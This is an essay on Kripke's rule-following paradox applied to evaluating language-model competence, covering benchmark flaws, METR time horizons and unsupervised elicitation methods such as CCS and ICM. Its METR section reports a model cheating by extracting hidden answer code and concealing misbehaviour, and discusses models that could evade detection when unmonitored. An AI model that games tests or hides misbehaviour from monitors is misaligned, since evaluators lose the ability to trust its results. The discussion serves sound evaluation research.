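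Warren can fairly reply that, on his theory, meaning addition consists in having the dispositions that Jones has. The second possibility, in which she has all of them but means something else, exists only if his theory is false, so an opponent can't assume it at the start. The opponent needs a case in which the theory gives a result that is, for independent reasons, hard to accept.

One example in Berg's (2025) *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* is a function that changes with the number of times a person has tried a sum. It gives the result of quaddition on every try whose number is prime (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and the ordinary sum on all others. A person who always answers 125 to 68 + 57 departs from this function only on the prime-numbered tries. These make up 25 of the first 100 tries but less than 8% of the first million, and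 their share keeps falling toward zero. Her answers are therefore stable for this function as well as for addition. Warren could probably repair the account by adding that she means the function her answers fit most closely, since they fit addition on every try.

Berg also imagines someone who calls cows "horses" on a dark, foggy night. The situation isn't normal, so Warren has to appeal to what the person would say in a normal one, and Berg thinks this makes the theory circular again. That seems wrong, because a person standing in fog still has a disposition to call the same animals "cows" in daylight, just as a glass wrapped in packing is still fragile.

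Two of Berg's other cases are harder to answer. The word "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. To decide whether a speaker uses it consistently, one first has to sort her uses into two groups, and the obvious way is by what she meant. Suppose she says "The shop is next to the bank" when the shop is next to the river but far from any place that keeps money. She may have said something true about the river or something false about a financial bank. Her dispositions don't settle which, because she has stable dispositions for both uses. Warren treats all questions of the form "n + m" as one group, but the skeptic can ask what makes them all uses of "+" in the same sense.

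The other case adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A woman calls both elms and beeches "elms", even in daylight, when she is rested, and every time she looks again. She believes that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. It seems clear that she often uses the word wrongly, but on Warren's theory her word "elm" means "elm or beech", so she is always right. Berg allows that a theory could appeal to her willingness to defer to people who know trees, but then the standard would come from other people's use of the word.

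Warren admits that his conditions don't exclude every mistake: "I do not claim that errors are impossible in normal situations." Berg replies that if a person's dispositions in normal situations determine what is correct, there is no standard by which their answers in those situations could be wrong. But an occasional slip conflicts with the overwhelming majority of the person's other answers, and Warren needs no further standard to call it a mistake. This defense fails only when most of the person's answers are mistakes.

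Smith may drop carries even when she is sober and rested, and do it again every time she checks. Warren would then have to say that she means carryless addition. He could accept this without absurdity, particularly if she also sees nothing wrong when she counts two piles of 19 coins and gets 38. Or he could treat her failure to carry as a form of interference. But nothing in his description of normal situations marks it as interference, and the obvious reason to call it that is that she ought to be adding.

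Smith has some dispositions when rested and others when drunk, and she really has both at the same time. Guardo asks why only the first set should determine what she means, an objection that doesn't depend on finding a counterexample. He argues that Warren has shown at most that *if* the right way to use a word is the way people are disposed to use it in normal conditions, then people aren't hopelessly wrong about most of their words. That doesn't show that those dispositions set the standard. Neuroscientists who say that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex can support the claim with scans and the effects of injuries. Guardo thinks a dispositional theorist needs to give a comparable explanation and hasn't done so.

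How serious this objection is depends on what kind of theory a dispositional theory should be. Guardo takes it to be an analysis of the concept of meaning, because Kripke's skeptic doubts that the concept makes sense. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002) instead treats a claim about which disposition a person has as a scientific hypothesis. A theorist could then defend the choice of disposition as part of the best explanation of the person's behavior, much as Harding and Sharadin ask what best explains an output.

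Another way to avoid the error problem is to define a concept by simple steps that people hardly ever get wrong. Båve prefers this approach in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, and thinks it was always implausible that meaning addition requires a disposition to get every sum right. For instance, a person has the concept "and" if she would at once infer "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", provided she considers the inference and has no reason against it. For addition, he suggests an inference about counting. Someone who knows that there are 3 cats and 4 dogs, and that no animal is both, would conclude that there are 3 + 4 cats and dogs in total.

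If Smith counts coins correctly but gets written sums wrong, this gives the attractive verdict that she has the concept of addition and that 28 is a mistake. But Båve's conditions mention inferences and reasons, so they don't meet Boghossian's demand for a description free of mental terms, and Båve doesn't claim that they do. His approach is also less useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concept Smith has, because carryless addition has simple steps of its own, such as "7 and 5 in one column leave 2". Anyone who gives the counting test priority over the column test has already decided that Smith's "+" is about counting.

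### One model and two best conditions

The same difficulty arises in a small test of a language model. Suppose an evaluator gives a model three sums, first with a direct prompt and then with a prompt that asks for a chain of thought. A real model would probably behave less neatly than the one in this example.

| Conditions | 12 + 13 | 19 + 19 | 47 + 25 | Score against addition | Score against carryless addition |
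|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 25 | 28 | 62 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 25 | 38 | 72 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An evaluator with an ordinary answer key will conclude that the chain-of-thought prompt is the best elicitation and that the direct prompt understates what the model can do. A second evaluator wants digits combined without carries, as some pencil-and-paper ciphers require, and has a key that lists 25, 28 and 62. That evaluator will conclude that the direct prompt is best and that the chain of thought interferes. Both follow the same procedure on the same model and see the same outputs, so they disagree only because their keys differ.

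Testing more sums wouldn't help. If the pattern holds for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, each function gets 100% under its own best conditions and about 24% under the other's, because the two functions agree only on the 1,980 pairs without a carry. Removing the disputed sums wouldn't help either. Both prompts get a perfect score on those 1,980 pairs whichever key the evaluator uses, so the evaluator can't use the scores to choose between the prompts.

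The earlier formula for a success rate left the standard of correctness implicit in the word "correctly". To make it explicit, let f be the function that gives the answer counted as correct for each question. Then

R_f(M, B) = the average, over all questions q in Q, of the probability that M answers f(q) under B.

Now let B_f be the allowed conditions under which R_f(M, B) is highest. A definition of competence by best elicitation says that

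M follows f if and only if R_f(M, B_f) is at least θ.

This definition uses the standard, f, twice. Its use in scoring is harmless, because any test of whether a model follows f has to compare the model's answers with f. Warren's theory likewise compares a person's answers with the sum. But the standard also appears in B_f, because the evaluator uses f to choose the conditions. Warren's theory doesn't do this, since his normal conditions are the same whichever function the theorist is considering.

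The second use allows one model to pass for two incompatible functions. Under any single set of conditions, a model can't give two different answers to the same question, so its scores against two functions can add up to at most 1 plus the share of questions on which the functions agree. For addition and carryless addition on two-digit pairs, that limit is about 1.24, so a model can't reach a θ of 0.95 for both. But when each function is scored under its own best conditions, the two scores can add up to 2, as they do here.

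Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis also implies that the model has both abilities. The outputs under the direct prompt are best explained as attempts at carryless addition, those under the chain-of-thought prompt as attempts at addition, and all of these attempts succeed. The analysis requires success under only one set of conditions for each ability.

Harding and Sharadin can accept this. People can also do two things with the same symbols, such as reading "chat" as an English word or a French one. The result is a problem only if someone asks which function the model *really* follows when it sees "+". The analysis doesn't settle that, and the problem resembles Berg's example of "bank". The direct and chain-of-thought outputs may be good and bad performances of one rule, or performances of two rules, and an evaluator who treats them all as attempts at one task has already assumed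 there is one rule.

Warren's conditions don't settle the choice between the prompts either. In the example, both sets of answers are general and stable, so the choice depends on which prompt is normal, and neither prompt impairs the model as drunkenness impairs a person. An evaluator might argue that a model needs room to reason as a person needs a clear head. That reason at least doesn't mention addition, but the evaluator would still have to answer Guardo's question of why what the model does with more room, rather than with less, should determine which rule it follows.

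Boghossian's argument about background beliefs also has a counterpart for language models, whether or not they have beliefs, because a model's answer depends on the text before the question. A page of homework by a child who never carries could lead a model to answer 28, and so could the instructions for a cipher or a story about a dishonest shopkeeper. Nobody could list every such text. Evaluators can remove all the earlier text, which gives them an advantage over Neil's observers, who can't remove his background beliefs. But in the example, the bare question is the prompt that produces 28.

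### When the circle matters

The two evaluators can both be right about what the model can do. The first claims that the model gets these sums right by the rules of addition when given a chain-of-thought prompt, and the second claims that it gets them right by the rules of carryless addition when given a direct prompt. Both are claims about capability relative to a stated standard. The first evaluator openly used addition to choose the prompt, which is what someone who needs a model that adds would want.

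Choosing the conditions by the answer key is circular, but it doesn't make claims about competence trivial, because it doesn't guarantee a high score. If the key contained random numbers, even the best ordinary prompt would score badly. An evaluator who sees a perfect score against an addition key therefore learns something about the model that they couldn't have known from the key alone.

This depends on sensible limits on the allowed conditions. Boghossian remarks that nobody would say a tortoise can overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. He is discussing whether a finite person could have dispositions about infinitely many cases, and he admits that nobody has a systematic account of which idealizations are acceptable. An evaluator who states the conditions along with the score at least lets other people judge whether those conditions are acceptable.

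The evaluators start to disagree when they turn their results into competence claims. The first says the model knows addition, and that the direct prompt leads to errors because it leaves no room to carry. The second says the model follows the carryless rule, and that writing out the steps disrupts it by adding a stray 1 to the next column. Each treats the other's best conditions as an auxiliary factor. But an auxiliary factor is something outside the competence under test, so we can't use the label to choose between the two explanations until we have said which competence that is. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence as success "under ideal conditions" has the same problem if "ideal" means only "highest-scoring".

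The perfect score under the best conditions doesn't favor either story, because each story has one. Most people will find the first story far more plausible, and they may be right, but they need other evidence to support it. They might point out that the model's training text contained a great deal of ordinary arithmetic and very little carryless arithmetic, or that the written steps show it carrying. That evidence would have to be judged separately from the score.

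A claim about a model's competence is supposed to be a discovery about the model. If an evaluator picks the chain-of-thought prompt because it produces the correct answer, 38, they can't cite that answer as evidence that the model's rule was addition all along.

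## The view that the evaluator sets the standard

A *deflationist* about competence thinks evaluators should ask whether a model meets a standard they supply, and need not settle what the model "really" knows. For example, a company that wants a model to add up invoices may not care which rule the model was following. It needs the totals to be right by ordinary arithmetic, which people agreed on long before language models existed.

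### Capability as a relation

For a deflationist, "This model can add" is short for the claim that the model reliably meets a standard of correctness f, on a stated range of questions, under at least one of the allowed sets of conditions. The short sentence leaves out the standard, the range and the conditions, much as "The shop is nearby" leaves out where the speaker is standing.

This view uses the same test as the definition of competence by best elicitation, and the test still uses f twice. But passing it no longer implies that the model *follows* f, so the circularity is harmless. One model can meet the standards of both addition and carryless addition under different prompts, just as one car can meet the emissions limits of two countries. Legislators choose those limits, and nothing in the engine determines what they should be. But whether the car meets them is a fact about the car,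 and its manufacturer can be wrong about it.

This also removes most of the basis for Kripke's skeptical argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57. It is arithmetically correct because it is the sum, whatever anyone means by "+", and "meta-linguistically" correct only if the person answering uses "+" to mean addition. The skeptic's doubts concern what people mean, but a deflationist can mark an answer using arithmetic alone.

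A skeptic could still ask what makes it true that the *evaluator* means addition by "+". The deflationist can reply only that the same doubt applies to every accountant and to the skeptic's own sums. This doubt is therefore no special reason to distrust tests of language models.

### Keeping the standard honest

If evaluators can choose any standard, they can choose a bad one. Someone could count printing "hello" as programming and announce that a model can program. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. An addition test in which no problem requires carrying has poor construct validity, because a model that drops every carry would still get full marks.

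Evaluators can check construct validity by asking whether the questions look like examples of the ability, and whether the scores agree with those on other tests of it and differ from those on tests of something else. They can also compare the test with the work the model will do in practice. All of these checks compare a test with a purpose, so evaluators can make them without knowing which rule the model follows.

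Two audits by OpenAI show how badly a standard can fail such a check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature, changes the code, and passes if the new code passes hidden tests. The projects' programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own solutions. People read the scores to learn whether models can fix software, and the hidden tests are a stand-in for that ability.

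OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

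OpenAI chose those 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but never guessed the hidden details would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have been due to flaws in the benchmark.

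Models could also pass for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting, "edit_only", that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from later versions of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

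OpenAI later retracted that recommendation too. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and engineers, five for each task, counted 249 in another. Some tests again required unstated details, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

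The top score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passed tasks. On the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

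The audits give the deflationist view some support. The engineers found the faults by comparing the tests with the problem descriptions and known solutions, without needing a theory of how the models worked. But the audits also show that evaluators can easily apply a different standard from the one they state. Three experts had reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it, and the hidden tests still rejected working solutions.

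### Three scores from the same attempts

Sometimes evaluators know exactly what a model did and still have to decide whether it counts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure.

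As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, comes from the same curve. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the same model would have a horizon of 12 hours or 3 hours depending on how reliable its users need it to be.

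In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating attempts.

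| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | — |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though the model and its attempts are the same. A deflationist would say that the three numbers measure different things. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate measures how well the model does the tasks under the rules. If it counts as success, the estimate measures how well the model gets a pass by any means. If cheating attempts are discarded, the estimate measures how well the model does when it attempts the task as set. This is much like Harding and Sharadin's method of discarding outputs that aren't attempts. They warn against discarding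 too much, and here it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

The questions are not equally useful, however. The estimate of over 270 hours, which counts cheating as success, is a poor measure even of how dangerous a model is. Someone worried about danger might want to count the cheating because finding exploits is a worrying skill in itself. But a model that finds the stored answer to a 200-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 200 hours of work, and most real projects have no stored answer to find.

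METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and the choice of standard is only part of the reason. The interval of 5 to 40 hours is wide even with the standard fixed, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons as long as 270 hours. It believes the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different prompts or instructions might have changed the score under any of the three standards.

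Less visible choices also affect the scores. The estimated horizons changed when METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, which METR (2026) attributed mainly to the new selection of tasks and to random noise. METR usually calculates human times from successful attempts only. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), also took failed human attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time across model generations changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A claim about the trend can therefore be fairly secure even when individual scores depend on the evaluator's choices.

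Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale for AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. He thinks every available measure captures something related to capability but not identical to it. A deflationist can accept his point about scales but would deny that there is a true capability for the measures to distort. On the deflationist's view, "how capable is it?" has no answer until someone says at what, and by which standard.

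### Whether a benchmark can replace a community

Kripke's response to the skeptic also relies on a public standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he modeled it on David Hume's treatment of causation and called it a "sceptical solution" because it concedes part of the skeptic's case. Kripke grants that no fact of the kind the skeptic demands makes it true that someone means addition by "+". But he calls the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable".

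Kripke describes when people are entitled to say that she means addition, instead of looking for such a fact. They must belong to a community of speakers and observe, in enough cases, that her use of "+" agrees with theirs. This doesn't define the correct sum as whatever the community answers. If it did, a whole community could never get a sum wrong, and the error problem would return on a larger scale.

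A deflationist avoids competence claims, whereas Kripke keeps them and changes when we are entitled to make them. His approach would let evaluators say that a model knows how to add once its answers agree with ours often enough. In practice, evaluators usually check this agreement with a benchmark, so it matters whether a benchmark can serve the same role as the community.

A benchmark can do part of what a community does when it judges answers. It stores answers that people have accepted and applies them in the same way to every model. But a community can also ask a new question, ask how someone got an answer, and change its mind. A working solution without a function called "get_annotation" would fail the hidden tests however often anyone ran them, and engineers had to notice that the tests were wrong. A fixed benchmark also can't produce a new problem to check whether a model has memorized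 the answers, as a teacher can with a pupil.

A benchmark seems to resemble a record of a community's past judgments, and in the SWE-bench audits that community was the engineers. AI agents now do some of the auditing too. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, agents flagged and investigated faulty tasks, and their classification of the faults overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases.

METR has also tried using people's judgment directly. In November 2026 it added tasks for which success is hard to define (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. These researchers are much closer to Kripke's community than a set of hidden tests is, but they all worked for one organization, and researchers elsewhere might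 have had different standards.

### What the position leaves out

A deflationist can draw conclusions about untested inputs from a random sample. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 two-digit sums at random and the model gets them all right. If the model's success rate on all two-digit sums were 99%, it would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is above 99%, whatever rule the model follows.

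That inference covers only the range from which the evaluator drew the sample. Barman and colleagues' results on longer numbers show that it doesn't extend to forty-digit sums. Even within a range, an average can hide large differences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents succeed without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A single success rate for "AI research" would misrepresent all three tasks.

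Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related complaint about benchmarks in general. They favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and he argues that this selects clear-cut work and leaves out much of the mess of real jobs. A deflationist can respond by limiting the claim to the tasks that evaluators tested. But people who use a model will give it other tasks, and they have to decide which differences from the tested tasks matter. Knowing how the model gets its answers would help them decide.

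The position also offers little help when evaluators don't know the right answer. They may know what would count as correct but be unable to work it out, as with an unsolved mathematical problem. The capability claim then makes sense, but they have no key to score the model's answer against. In other cases, such as when a model recommends a new direction for research, they don't agree on what would count as correct, and until they do there is no definite claim to test. Such cases may become more common as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the report on METR's November results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure.

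The deflationist replies that most decisions don't require more than this. A company can check a sample of its own invoices. METR reached a much weightier conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable time horizon. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and did not mention which rules the model follows. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

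This reply is convincing when future tasks resemble past ones and someone will notice the mistakes. It is weaker when the evaluator must judge whether a model is hiding misbehavior, a problem METR discusses. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehavior openly enough for people to catch it, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that it had only learned to evade detection. A model that obeys the rules would get the same score on every monitored test as one that breaks them only when nobody can tell, whichever standard the evaluator chose. METR thinks that ruling out such hidden misbehavior would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

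## Whether good conditions can be specified without an answer key

A company that only wants correct invoice totals can use an answer key to choose its prompts. This doesn't work for someone who wants to find out which rule a model follows, because whoever wrote the key had to choose a rule first. They need conditions they can describe and have some reason to trust before they look at the disputed answers. Machine-learning researchers have tried several such conditions, mostly because labels are expensive or because nobody knows the right answers.

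### Choosing a prompt with only a few labels

In ordinary practice, the best prompt is the one that scores highest on labeled examples, meaning questions with known answers. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out how many labels this takes. Researchers at the time admired language models for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, but GPT-3's developers had first compared prompt wordings on a separate labeled set. The developers of CLIP, which classifies images without seeing examples of the task, reported a 5% gain in accuracy from tuning prompts alone. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned those prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images.

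Perez and colleagues then tried to choose prompts using only the five labeled examples already in the prompt. They tested nine models on simple facts, such as where Dante was born, with about twelve wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact. One method, *cross-validation*, shows the model four of the examples and measures the probability the model gives to the fifth one's answer. It repeats this for each example and picks the wording with the best total. Another method goes through the examples in order and has the model predict each answer from the examples before it.

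Neither method worked well. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt. Using up to 40 labeled examples didn't clearly help, and neither did more computation.

These models are long out of date, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones. But Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labeled example that influenced any choice, including the choice of decoding strategy, and that advice still applies. By that count, an evaluator who copies a setting from an earlier paper because it worked there is using that paper's labels too.

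### How much of a top score is luck

Choosing the highest of many scores also overstates accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions. Each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, and the prompts make their errors independently. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 60 + 2.25 × 4.9, or 71%, even though the prompt that earned it is no better than the others.

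Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the effect smaller. If the results of any two prompts had a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score would be about 65.5%. With independent errors and 1,000 questions instead of 100, it would be about 63.5%. Luck probably also widens the gap that Perez and colleagues report, since they seem to have used the same test questions to pick the best prompt and to score it.

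An evaluator can correct for luck by testing the winning prompt on fresh questions, where it will score about 60% again. But grading the fresh questions also requires an answer key, so the circularity remains. The two evaluators who disagreed about carrying could both confirm their choice of prompt on thousands of new sums, and neither would be reporting a lucky score.

### Familiar inputs, decoding and votes

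One possible condition is that each question be asked in a form that was common in the training data, which an evaluator can require without knowing the answers. It gives them a reason to write 23 + 34 in digits rather than Roman numerals, even if they don't know that the sum is 57. Most evaluators can't see a model's training data, but they can reasonably guess that sums in it are more often written in digits.

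However, ordinary text contains common mistakes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs, and language models tend to repeat those beliefs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes a preamble that improved models' answers. It introduces a Professor Smith, who takes every question literally and avoids common myths. Few questions in ordinary text come with such a preamble, so the models did worse when the questions took their more familiar form, and researchers needed the correct answers to find that out.

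Restricting a test to familiar inputs also removes some of the cases that matter most for a competence claim. An evaluator who excludes long numbers as unfamiliar would miss the collapse that Barman and colleagues found, and couldn't tell whether the model had learned addition or a rule that matches addition only on short numbers.

*Greedy decoding*, which always takes the top-scoring token, is even easier to describe without answers. It removes the randomness of sampling, but the top-scoring token isn't always part of the answer the model favors overall. Suppose that on an addition problem a model gives "47" a probability of 40%, "57" 35% and "fifty-seven" 25%. Greedy decoding returns 47, although the model puts 60% of its probability on the number 57. An evaluator could instead add up the probabilities of different spellings before choosing, which requires knowing that "57" and "fifty-seven"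 are the same number but not that it is the correct one. These are at least two neutral ways to determine the model's preference, and they give different results. Most people would choose between them by checking which one gives the correct sum, which requires the answer key.

Majority voting, which draws many answers and keeps the most common, avoids this problem if the evaluator treats both spellings as one answer. Unlike a score that counts any success among many samples, it produces an answer without a key. With enough samples, voting removes scattered errors, but it almost always returns a wrong answer if that is the model's most common one. If the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, a vote among 11 samples is right about 75% of the time and a vote among 101 about 98%. If those percentages are reversed, the votes are right about 25%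 and 2% of the time.

### Longer reasoning

Room for reasoning is better justified than the other conditions, because extra passes through the model should help with problems with many steps, whatever the answers are. An evaluator might therefore propose giving every model as much room as it can use.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether longer reasoning can make models less accurate. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed highly accurate as their reasoning got longer. The researchers suspected that existing benchmarks missed some failures, so they built five main tasks to look for them and found conditions under which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. They counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because they designed the tasks to produce failures, the results don't show how often this happens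 in ordinary use. But they do show that more reasoning isn't always more favorable.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of work. According to the survey, extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant lines of reasoning and something reliable then evaluates or combines them. Otherwise it may only produce more of the same mistakes. This is sensible advice, but "reliable" here means likely to pick correct answers. An evaluator can specify 10,000 tokens of reasoning without an answer key, but needs one to apply "as much reasoning as helps", because without it they can't tell when the reasoning has stopped helping.

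Researchers had independent reasons to try step-by-step reasoning and voting, but if these settings had lowered benchmark scores, evaluators probably wouldn't have made them standard. Although this doesn't make the settings bad, their good reputation came partly from answer keys, even when an evaluator who uses them today has no key.

### Looking for truth by its consistency

A more ambitious idea is that true answers fit together in a way that false ones usually don't. If so, an evaluator could look for the set of answers that fits together best and treat it as what the model knows. Collin Burns and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), using *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

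CCS works on a model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers make two inputs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations for each input and returns a probability that the input is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

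(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe is confident about one of the two, and neither term uses marked answers.

The total is 0.01 whether the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 or gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9, which would mean that cats aren't mammals. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues identified the true group by checking which assignment agreed with the marked answers more than half the time. This check uses very little information from the answer key, but they needed that information to distinguish truth from falsehood.

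Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can score perfectly on the formula by tracking any property that a question either has or lacks. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, and does the reverse for "No", both terms are zero. The property could be whether a claimed sum is correct by ordinary addition, whether it is correct by carryless addition, or whether the question contains the letter k.

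The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues asked about the sentiment of movie reviews and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) when the words were included. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

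Nobody would build a real dataset with "Banana" at the end of half the questions, and the methods' success on ordinary prompts counts in their favor. Farquhar and colleagues also admit that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's opinion. But their more general worry doesn't depend on these details. A model that predicts text written by many people probably represents what different groups and individuals believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Stricter consistency tests may therefore rule out "Banana" but not the beliefs of someone who consistently believes in astrology.

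CCS seems to gain little from consistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that its predictions largely agreed with those of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. Both methods seem to find whatever is most prominent in the activations. Researchers can remove one distraction, the difference between inputs ending in "Yes" and those ending in "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either.

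### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues made a much more successful attempt in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels. In a typical task, each example is a question with a proposed answer, and the label is "True" or "False".

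ICM gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

For each example, the researchers show the model all the others with their labels and record the log probability it gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one arithmetic problem that are both marked true. Without this term, the search could score well by marking everything true, since those labels are very easy to predict. α, initially 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

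The claims 19 + 19 = 38, 19 + 19 = 28, 47 + 25 = 72 and 47 + 25 = 62 can be labeled in different ways. One set of labels marks the ordinary sums as true, and another marks as true the carryless sums, which are calculated without carrying. Neither set contains a contradiction, so their scores depend only on the model's probabilities. If the model gives each label in the ordinary set a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three, and each label in the carryless set 0.8, the ordinary set scores higher, with 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21, against 50 × 4 × ln 0.8, or about −45. The carryless set would have won if the model had found its pattern easier to predict.

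There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step.

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the examples labeled so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to relabel the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
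5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

The fourth step lets the search escape from a mediocre set of labels that no single change would improve. If a change lowers the score by Δ, the search keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually declines. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1.

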